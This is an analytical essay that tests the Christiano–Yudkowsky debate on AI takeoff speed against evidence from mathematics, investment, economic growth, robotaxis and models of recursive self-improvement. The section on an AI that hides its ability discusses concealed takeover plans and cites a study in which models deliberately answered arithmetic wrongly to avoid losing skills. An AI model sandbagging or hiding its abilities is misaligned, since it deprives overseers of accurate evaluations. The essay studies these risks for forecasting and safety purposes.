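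The next tests were open problems, which no human has solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of those posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) counted 111 whose status changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of these changes came from rediscovering old solutions. By July 2026, AI had made significant contributions to research without human help. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page gives the example of the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The following month, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had obtained new results on ten open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about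 $2,000 worth of computing.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 problems out of about 4,000 it had tried. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements rather than searching for exceptions. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

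On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like it had happened before in science.

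This shocked mathematicians. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the first days after OpenAI's release. Tim Santens had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favorite technique of his in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, and wrote "I am stunned." djbinder compared the experience to what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo.

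Steady progress can produce a surge like this, because a list of open problems is an unusual kind of test. Mathematicians have already removed every question they could answer, so an AI that improves year after year will solve almost nothing on the list until it nears the level of the best humans. Suppose that its odds of solving a typical problem rise tenfold each year, and that it tries the same 4,000 problems each time:

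| Year | Odds of solving a problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 364 |
| 4 | Even | 2,000 |

These numbers are only an illustration. The AI's odds improve by the same factor in the third year as before, but the public sees a handful of curiosities turn into hundreds of theorems. The way companies work makes the change look even sharper. OpenAI, for example, ran one model on thousands of problems and published the results on a single day.

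So the surge does not show that AI itself jumped, but it does weaken Christiano's view somewhat. In September 2021 he expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from decent amateur to world champion level, while AI took less than two and a half years to go from struggling with school math problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano could fairly reply that in 2021 he described theorem proving as a field with little investment and many easy gains left, which is where he expects rapid progress. But by 2025 the largest AI companies were competing in the field, and the fastest progress came after that.

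The results fit Yudkowsky's view better in how they appeared than in where they came from. The surge was the kind of surface jump he had in mind, and no familiar graph showed its date or size in advance. But Epoch AI had written beforehand that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, so people following the scores could see roughly what was coming. The work also came from the industry's best-funded companies, using successors of models they already sold, rather than from a small team with an odd prototype.

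The practical effects have also been small so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some of the ideas to be useful once people understood them. A sudden advance in a valued intellectual field can therefore leave the rest of the world mostly unchanged, at least for some months.

People knew beforehand that the important threshold was the champion's rating in Go and the edge of human knowledge in mathematics, so a steady trend could at least suggest when AI would reach it. But nobody knows what score on any test corresponds to being able to escape human control. Yudkowsky told Christiano that smooth trends might well underlie the end of the world, and that someone who had watched it happen on a few other planets could use them to predict the date.

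## The evidence from the economy: growth, regulation and slow adoption

Christiano thought capable AI could not stay economically unimportant for long. AI that does valuable work earns money, which attracts investment in better AI, which earns more. He therefore expected spending and output to rise visibly for years before any system was strong enough to take control. Yudkowsky thought this process would stall near the start because laws and institutions keep most improvements out of the economy. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI appeared that could act without anyone's permission.

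### What the two men forecast

In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano described what he would consider "crazy". Google alone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chipmakers would expand so fast that they bid up the price of everything they buy. Investors would value AI companies so highly that a significant fraction of world output went into AI research. Spending on AI and its hardware would be in the trillions of dollars, compared with roughly $110 billion a year in 2021, nearly all of which went to hardware.

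Yudkowsky asked whether the trillions would come from current profits or from hopes of future ones. Christiano said they would come mostly from hopes, though he thought AI revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

The size of the investment mattered to Christiano because nobody can easily leap ahead in a field that has already spent trillions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people were "jumping from $100B of R&D ever to $1T in a single year". This is a demanding condition because it compares one year's spending with everything the field had spent before. A field that grew so abruptly would have had no time to use up the easy improvements.

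Christiano also offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", and he thought such growth very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, which was sensible, since world output shrank by about 3% in 2020 and then grew by about 6% in 2021. Yudkowsky found 10% growth hard to imagine unless, for example, somebody used a language model to flood Twitter with persuasive messages in favor of building more houses. Such growth was possible under his model, but he said that if AI clearly caused it, he would accept that events were unfolding more as Christiano expected.

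A week later, in the log by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that once a single AGI project had cost more than $50 billion, an outside observer should start to lean weakly towards Christiano. At $10 trillion the evidence would be much stronger, perhaps 20 to 1. Christiano estimated that the whole effort, including chip factories and data centers, would cost around $10 trillion. He expected AI hardware and software to make up 10–20% of the economy by the time AI was driving its own improvement.

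He also said it would count against his view if the AI industry stayed small, if AI looked very smart but added little value, or if Google automated its own work in a giant project that had no great effect on anyone else.

### Vaccines, houses, translators and cars

Yudkowsky thought the economy had come to reject "improvement based on small amounts of cleverness" and to reward only cleverness great enough to get around the rules. His main example was vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that could design one in an hour would not get it to market noticeably sooner.

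He made the same point about housing. He said governments could double output by opening their borders and letting people build houses, but they do neither. If building houses is illegal, he said, it will be illegal for AIs too. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but it would not remove the barriers to trade and migration, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

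His last example was the self-driving car. A car that can handle 99% of situations is almost worthless on ordinary roads. It would work in a new city with fences and gates to keep all other cars out, but nobody was building one. He expected that the company whose AI ended the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators would have approved it a few years too late.

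The vaccine example is weaker than it looks. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Much of that time went on trials, which have to run until enough unvaccinated volunteers have caught the disease. Regulators could have shortened the trials by letting volunteers infect themselves deliberately, so part of the delay was a choice. But much of it was needed to find out whether the vaccine worked, and a cleverer designer would have had to wait too.

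### Factories, chips and willing governments

When asked where there was room for an AI revolution, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data center. He agreed that some governments would refuse to let people build these, but thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision".

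Governments differed somewhat over vaccines. Russia registered one in August 2020, before running large trials. The difference was only months, but an AI boom needs only a few willing governments, because companies can build factories and data centers wherever the rules allow.

Christiano did not understand why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and healthcare. Nobody expected those industries to lead an explosion in growth, he said, and they have little effect on other industries. He was more interested in the computer industry and the mines, factories and power plants that supply it. Cotra agreed that large gains could come in places that customers never see and regulators mostly ignore, such as chip design and shipping.

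This shifted Yudkowsky's view a little. He said that if chip production started to absorb AI at every stage, with no other bottleneck, it would matter much more to a FOOM than he usually imagined. The production of computing power could then grow enormously while total output grew only a little. In his example, the economy grows by only 10%, and that growth comes from a quadrupling in the production of computing power, which started at 2.5% of output.

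Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the part that AI can reach. Suppose people need all goods in fixed proportions, and AI takes over a share s of the economy's work at no cost. The people it frees can move to the remaining work, so output rises by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s):

| Share of work AI takes over | Largest rise in output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
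| 75% | 300% |

This model is pessimistic because it ignores that people buy more of whatever becomes cheap. But it explains how AI could be superhuman at a tenth of all work and hardly affect growth. To double output while the rest of the economy stood still, AI would have to automate half of all work. Christiano's view depends on most of the economy being open to AI, and Yudkowsky's on the law closing most of it off.

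### Shulman's survey of the economy

Shulman addressed this in a log that MIRI published on December 4, 2021, as part of the series that Ngo and Yudkowsky had started. He did not accept that regulation "strangles all big GDP boosts". He went through the official breakdown of American output by industry and asked what was holding automation back in each industry.

| Sector | Rough annual value | Shulman's view of the obstacles |
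|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Robots still cost too much for many tasks |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | Room for AI in sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery stores, hotels | About $1 trillion | Mostly permitted, but robots must be cheap |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Development almost wholly unregulated |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators keen, technology not yet good enough |
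| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Limits of robotics software |

He thought AI could also get into the most heavily regulated professions, because a licensed doctor or lawyer could pass on a machine's advice and serve many more clients. Very persuasive chatbots could sell things and coach manual workers through skilled jobs. He thought AI of this kind could more than double output, even though the industries it failed to improve would take up a growing share of spending.

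That last claim goes further than Shulman's list of sectors supports. The sectors with figures add up to perhaps $6–7 trillion, while American output in 2021 was about $23 trillion. If AI took over all the work in those sectors and nothing else, output would rise by roughly 40% in the simple model above. To reach a doubling, Shulman also has to include the doctors, the lawyers and the coached manual workers, and licensing rules and professional habits matter most in those cases.

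Yudkowsky tested Shulman's way of thinking against the Covid-19 pandemic. He said that someone reasoning this way in early 2020 would have predicted that some permissive country would let companies build vaccine factories well before approval and sell early doses at high prices, shaming other governments into following. Shulman replied that drugs are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that even there the pandemic brought a dramatic improvement on normal practice. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Shulman had bet correctly that approval would be unusually fast, though he lost a bet at even odds that the United States would control the pandemic.

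Yudkowsky and Shulman also disagreed about how to allow for human folly. Yudkowsky objected that Shulman's survey was a list of cheerful ingredients, with no indication of how many teaspoons of disaster to add. Shulman replied that the growth statistics already include a normal amount of disaster, because governments and companies made mistakes throughout the period the statistics cover. He argued that AI would be so powerful that its effect would still be very large after "a historically typical haircut". This is a good reply if resistance to AI is about as strong as resistance to earlier technologies. If people resist larger or faster changes harder, past growth will make forecasters too optimistic.

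Shulman's overall forecast mixed the two positions. He thought AI at a broadly human level would lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year. He expected a great deal of economic value to "leak out" before then from systems with worse general intelligence than people but far more experience. He also expected the effects to speed up, because later systems could help manage their own introduction.

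He predicted that companies' purchases of AI chips would keep growing enormously and would be worth the money. Yudkowsky found this fairly plausible. He could imagine a world that used huge numbers of AI chips "on the economic fringes", mostly for entertainment, while the rest of the economy stagnated. But he objected to the idea that the industries that supply everything else would grow too.

### An AI that hides its ability

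Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking economic statistics would give no warning included slow adoption and concealment. While an AI planning to take over pretended to be weak, growth would be lower than its true ability allowed. Astral Codex Ten treats the two reasons separately.

Yudkowsky also thought developers might hide what their AI could do. If a company's AI could design tiny self-copying factories that weren't yet good enough to be decisive, the company would wait to show them off, because doing so would attract unwelcome attention. He also described a company that used its AI on a dozen internal projects, let it improve itself, and debated whether to tell any outsider. Companies already keep some powerful systems to themselves for a time, as OpenAI did with the model behind its October 2026 mathematics results.

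Some evidence suggests that AI models will hide abilities. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported that several models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading a document that said developers would remove their skills if they scored too well. Some wrote out the plan in reasoning that the researchers could read. Yudkowsky had expected this clumsy kind of concealment to come first, and developers did not stop building stronger models because of it.

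Concealment explains a lack of warning better than a lack of growth, however. Developers compare models on paid work and train them to do it better, so a model that pretended to be bad at programming would be replaced by a rival. An AI can hide its plans, or its skill at breaking into computers, with much less risk of being replaced. Economists would then see strong growth from a commercially successful AI without seeing that it was dangerous.

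### What the lags have hidden so far

Yudkowsky's argument about slow adoption contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that lags in adoption keep AI's abilities out of the economic statistics, and the second is that the lags don't affect those abilities, so AI keeps improving even while it is little used in the economy. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* similarly distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", and says that decisions about deployment affect the impact takeoff much more.

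The claim about statistics has held up well. According to the International Monetary Fund, the world economy grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, about the same as when Christiano and Yudkowsky were talking. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is fast for a rich country but not unprecedented. Part of that growth came from building data centers, which counts as output whether or not the AI inside them is useful. If AI were already making people much more productive, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years.

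These figures are ordinary, even though AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics that year and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano had said that one sign against his view would be AI that looked very smart but didn't add much value. The proofs are too recent to have affected output, but models that could write good software had been on sale for well over a year.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, so the lag did not come from people failing to try AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that if the world lasted until 2035, neural networks might be as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. About a billion people used the internet in 2005, so AI reached the 2005 level about nine years early.

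Heavy use of AI has had little measured effect mainly for reasons other than regulation, since hardly any law stops an office worker from using a chatbot. Many people use chatbots for small tasks, somebody still has to catch the mistakes, and much of the use is free, so it barely counts towards output. Yudkowsky noted a related problem in 2021, that competing AI companies may earn far less than their products are worth to users. Companies also have to reorganize before they get the full benefit of a new technology, even when no regulator is holding them back. The economist Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took about 40 years from the first power stations to get large gains from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings around them.

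Overall growth statistics would change little even if AI's share of the economy were growing very fast. The objection that growth should already be rising was common enough by June 2024 that *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) gave it its own section. The answer is mostly arithmetic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, up from about $250 billion in 2024. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so that increase adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to its growth. Raising growth from 3% to 10% would take more than $8 trillion of extra output in a single year, over ten times what these companies plan to invest in 2026.

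Christiano's 10% forecast is therefore still open. He predicted that such a year would come before doom but gave no date, so ordinary growth in 2026 cannot refute him. It does mean that if a takeover happened in the next year or two, his forecast would probably be wrong.

### Driverless cars after five years

Self-driving cars allow a more precise test, because both men mentioned them and regulators publish figures. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports 14 cities where the public could ride in cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. The service is growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Waymo set out to add that area within one week.

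Waymo's driverless service is also still small. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulator data to show that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. California's 39 million people make perhaps three trips a day each, so Waymo carried fewer than one trip in 2,000. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

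Christiano expected self-driving cars to be in broad use by the time anyone was close to ending the world. As of late 2026, they are in broad use in only a few cities. Yudkowsky thought ten years would be enough for many countries to approve them, and five of those years have passed.

The reasons for the delay fit Shulman's account better than Yudkowsky's. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, almost a year before the chats, so at least one state had already allowed one. For years afterwards, Waymo had to make its cars safe in busier cities and bring down their cost. California did not allow paid driverless rides across San Francisco until August 2023. Governments differed, as Christiano said they would, and Waymo expanded first where it was welcome. But regulation does not explain the miles driven without a passenger.

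### Whether the lags slowed AI itself

Yudkowsky's other claim, that AI can keep improving with little use in the economy, is harder to reconcile with Christiano's chain. If lags keep AI from earning money, investors should lose interest and research should slow for lack of funds. Yudkowsky himself said that investment would grow rapidly mainly if AI made huge profits that officials could not effectively ban, as had happened with Bitcoin.

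Investment has grown much faster than he expected. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and some of the rest went on warehouses.

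Revenue is much smaller. Anthropic reported $17 billion for the third quarter in a securities filing, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion. Their combined revenue was more than five times that of the same quarter of 2025, so AI has not stayed small and stagnant. If it had, that would have been another sign in Yudkowsky's favor. At that rate, though, the two companies take in only a little over $100 billion a year. Even if the large cloud companies' AI sales are several times as much, the total is far short of the trillions that Christiano thought probable.

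Half of the scenario that Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" has therefore happened, since annual investment is close to a trillion dollars but revenue is far lower. His remark was a poor forecast of investment. Commitments have also far exceeded his figure of $50 billion for a single project, as Anthropic alone had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. He was closer to right about revenue, though the scenario was set in the last years before AGI, and revenue still has time to grow.

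Christiano was right about the motive. Companies are investing mostly "in hopes of future profit". Fitzgerald calculates that the cash the four companies had left after investment fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. This figure was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Ehsan reports that the five largest technology companies can no longer cover their spending with money from their operations (*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, 2026). Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that profits had to come first. Companies needed almost nobody's permission to release chatbots and coding assistants, and the early success of these products persuaded investors to pay for what might come next.

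Google has not quite met Christiano's forecast for it. It plans to invest $195–205 billion in 2026, but that is its whole investment budget, and it does not say how much goes towards automating AI research. In 2021, the idea of a company investing that much in a year was strange enough to serve as an example of the world going crazy.

The jump that would have favored Yudkowsky did not happen. Investment by the four companies almost tripled between 2024 and 2026, growing about 70% a year. If they spend a trillion dollars in 2027, they will have spent at least $1.2 trillion in the previous three years. These figures are for capital spending, whereas Christiano was talking about research and development. But most of the new equipment is for training and running AI, and research spending would have had to follow a very different path to meet his condition.

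Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that total spending can rise steadily while one part of it jumps. The crucial system might lie on what he called a "weird outskirt" of the industry. Company-wide figures cannot rule that out, but they do show that a great many well-funded teams are now looking for such opportunities, which makes it less likely that a cheap and decisive one has gone unnoticed.

On the whole, slow adoption has done little to slow AI progress, as Yudkowsky expected. But this gives only limited support to his case, which required AI to improve without attracting much investment, in a field with so few competitors that one project could leap ahead. Instead, investors put large sums into the field before AI's effects appeared in the economic statistics. Christiano expected gradual progress because the field would be crowded, and that reasoning can hold even if world output never doubles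 in four years. The doubling criterion he chose in 2018 measures the part of his argument most exposed to slow adoption.

Some lags do hold back AI itself. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity, and Meta will not start leasing two large sites in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029. Money may also become a limit. If investment kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach 10% of present world output, the bottom of Christiano's range, in a little over five years. The four companies cannot fund that from their current earnings, so AI would have to start bringing in trillions of dollars, or investors would have to keep expecting it to.

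## Theories of AI that improves AI

Regulation can keep AI out of hospitals and building sites, but few laws stop AI companies from using AI in their own research. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to do most of that research eventually. They disagreed about how progress would speed up along the way.

### Christiano's crossover argument

Christiano assumed that AI's contribution to AI research would grow smoothly. AI would therefore have to match human researchers before overtaking them, and at that point it would improve AI only about as fast as they do. If people have been doubling AI's output about once a year, the first doubling driven by AI should also take roughly a year.

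Each doubling then makes the researcher twice as productive, so the next takes half as long. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano described a run of year-long doublings, followed by one that took six months and another that took three. Counting from the start of the last year-long doubling, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − 1/2) = 24 months.

| Doubling | How long it takes | AI output afterwards | Time left in the 24 months |
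|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 2 times the start | 12 months |
| 2nd | 6 months | 4 times | 6 months |
| 3rd | 3 months | 8 times | 3 months |
| 5th | 23 days | 32 times | 23 days |
| 10th | 17 hours | 1,024 times | 17 hours |

Fewer than five doublings fit into the first 23 months, and all the others come in the last month. Real growth would hit some physical limit before completing them, but even this "gradual" path ends in something very like FOOM. It differs from Yudkowsky's path in having a year or two of obvious acceleration beforehand.

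Christiano thought this series was close to the fastest plausible takeoff. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human researchers and that earlier AI had no physical effect on the economy. He called that view unlikely "but at least coherent". He added that the first year could be shorter if human investment rose steeply just before the crossover.

The yearly doubling has some support. Christiano cited an OpenAI study in which the computing power needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved in a little over a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a similar rate for language models. They trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design added a further factor of 3.7. Combined, these gains made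 training about 44 times more efficient in six years, which is a doubling every 13 months. The figures may not hold for the largest models, which benefit less from carefully selected data.

Christiano also suggested estimating how long any given AI would take to FOOM without human help. He guessed that this time was halving each year, which would mean that an AI needing two years comes before one needing two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted that the slower AI would come more than two years earlier, so it might not have time to finish before the faster one arrived. On Christiano's guess it would have plenty of time, because two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, and closing that gap takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years of ordinary progress.

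Cotra thought Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about where this graph begins. No amount of time would have been enough for GPT-3, so at some point the time required has to change from infinite to finite. Yudkowsky expected the first finite value to be small, while Christiano expected it to be large and then fall. Nobody can check this by looking at early systems because, as Christiano said, nobody would build an AI that improved itself too slowly to be useful.

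Cotra also pointed out that Yudkowsky had not committed to a takeoff lasting hours. He had said AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if it was in the middle of a FOOM, or in a couple of years if the process was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano's series also gives roughly a couple of years.

### Yudkowsky's criticality analogy

Christiano wrote in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In their logged conversation, Yudkowsky replied that simple models of self-improvement do not behave that way, and compared them to a nuclear chain reaction.

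If a reactor has multiplication factor k, one starting neutron leads to an expected total of 1 + k + k² + … neutrons over all generations, which equals 1 / (1 − k) when k is below 1. With k = 0.999, the total is 1,000 neutrons. With k = 1.001, it grows without limit. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. An AI with k just below 1 would eventually stop finding improvements, while one with k just above 1 would keep going.

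The analogy shows that a small change can decide whether growth runs away, but it reveals little about how fast the growth is. At k = 1.001, the neutron count doubles every 693 generations. That is quick in a reactor because the generations are short. The first reactor, in Chicago, reached a k of about 1.0006, and its power doubled every two minutes. If a generation of AI research took a month, 693 generations would take 58 years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires k to rise well above 1 or research cycles to become very short.

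Yudkowsky expected AI to shorten development cycles. Astral Codex Ten quotes his answer to Ray Kurzweil, who thought computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked why minds that thought a million times faster than people would still need 18 months to design the next generation. At that speed, 18 months of human thinking would take 47 seconds. This is a good objection to assuming the old rate must continue, but chipmakers also have to build factories and test the chips, and faster thinking does not speed up those steps by nearly as much.

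Alexander could not see what would correspond to a neutron escaping from the reactor, since a researcher who makes a discovery keeps it. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is therefore "critical" in some sense. He imagined an immortal Elon Musk who could edit his own brain, working alone to make himself smarter. If the first breakthrough takes him a year and raises his IQ by one point, the next might take longer, because he has already made the easiest discoveries, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion happens only if the gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty.

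Alexander is right that nothing leaks away, but growing difficulty can play much the same part as lost neutrons. Economists describe it with a number often written r, which is how many times the quality of the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, its research output is proportional to its quality, and the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

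| r | Second doubling takes | Time until growth runs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 7.1 months | 2.5 years |
| No growing difficulty | 6 months | 2 years |

This model does have Yudkowsky's threshold, at r = 1, but growth does not change abruptly there. At r = 0.9 the second doubling takes 13 months, and at r = 1.1 it takes a little over 11. Observers would need years of data to tell the two cases apart. Christiano's series is the bottom row, so it assumes that discoveries never get harder to make, which is a surprisingly aggressive assumption for a gradualist.

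### Human and AI labor as joint inputs

Alexander guessed that Christiano would treat AI research as the product of human and AI labor. As AI improves, each breakthrough takes fewer hours of human work. It will take 0.001 hours before it takes none, so little changes when the last human leaves. Yudkowsky could reply that no AI can do two thirds of groundbreaking research, because that takes a fully general mind. Alexander disagreed because in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems.

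Yudkowsky could also say that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. Alexander doubted this too, because Codex probably made AI research a little easier and superintelligence did not follow within days. For Yudkowsky to be right, there would have to be a long gap in which better AI brought no further benefit, and Alexander saw no evidence of one.

The weak point in Alexander's account is his claim about the last human, whose truth depends on how easily AI can substitute for people. If every breakthrough needs a fixed list of steps, and AI does its share instantly, research becomes twice as fast when AI does half the steps, ten times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. AI could then improve steadily for years with modest effects on research, which would accelerate abruptly as the last human steps disappeared. If people can reorganize their research around whatever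 AI does well, research would speed up more gradually.

AI research also requires computing power to run experiments. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from AI companies' spending whether extra research labor can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their analysis implied that it easily can, while another, which accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments, implied that it hardly can. If the second version is right, a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would achieve much less than the first version implies.

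### Measuring the speed of progress

These theories all assume that AI progress has a speed, an idea Yudkowsky disliked. When Christiano described early self-improving AI as much slower than people, Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 could probably type faster than a person. He thought GPT-3 was less useful than a human civilization because it was less complete and less able to manage on its own. A system that lacks an essential ability may never finish a job, however long it works.

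Christiano suggested measuring how long AI takes to do a given task, how good the result is, and how well it does at the task "Make further AI progress, without human input". He expected steady improvement on all of them. Yudkowsky asked whether any such measure would have captured the change in quality that many people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano preferred to talk about particular applications, and pointed out that GPT-3 had also cost about 100 times as much as GPT-2.

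METR's time horizons now give researchers something close to what Christiano proposed, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Yudkowsky's doubt also remains. In November 2026, OpenAI published a graph of how well its models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". This is fair, but it concerns what a given score means. Researchers can still detect when progress on a fixed measure has sped up, and the theories of self-improvement make predictions about such speedups.

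### Models of takeoff since 2023

In 2023 Davidson put numbers on many of these assumptions. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that getting from the first to the second would take 10,000 times more "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As AI automated more of the work on chips and algorithms, it would speed up its own development, which he estimated would shorten takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

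Davidson gave even odds that the takeoff would last less than three years, a 25% chance that it would last less than one, and a 10% chance that it would last less than three months. He put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15% even if progress was continuous. His odds depended heavily on how hard AGI is to build. If training it took 10^31 operations with the algorithms of 2020, instead of 10^36, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose to about 40%. He thought superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to slow down.

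Later models mostly cover the case where better software alone drives the loop, with a fixed stock of chips. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research organization Forethought, started their model when AI can do all AI research. They assumed that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster at first, that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6 with a best guess of 1.2, and that software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

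The initial speed-up matters a great deal. At r = 1.2, a process whose first doubling takes a year takes nine years to run away. If full automation immediately made it eight times faster, it would take about 14 months. Christiano would object that some of this speed-up must come earlier, while AI is still only helping. An earlier speed-up would make the last stage less abrupt but also make it start sooner.

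The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has a model in which AI first takes over programming, then learns to judge which experiments are worth running, and finally surpasses the best human researchers. The group uses METR's time horizons to estimate when the first step will arrive. It calls this step the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

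This change came partly from data, because newer models had kept to the fast trend, and partly from judgment. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, he cut the task length to one year. He estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, so this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

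These models use Christiano's method, since they extend continuous processes and contain no hidden core of generality, but their results are often closer to what Yudkowsky feared. The results vary widely because nobody knows precisely enough what r is or how much computing power limits research.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) contains some of the clearest evidence against the idea that an intelligence explosion was already under way. The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

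This finding fits the theory of joint inputs well. If AI handles 12% of changes alone and gives no help with the rest, programming becomes at most 14% faster, and programming is only part of research. AI certainly helps with the other 88% too, but the speed of the work still depends on people. Yudkowsky could also compare this to a reactor below criticality, so the finding does little to show whether he or Christiano is right.

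The company's message soon changed. On November 29, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This may be consistent with the October report if AI's contribution grew during the autumn or had been too small to show in the index. But the remark included no measurements, so the October report deserves more weight.

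The evidence for acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on company data that outsiders rarely see. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

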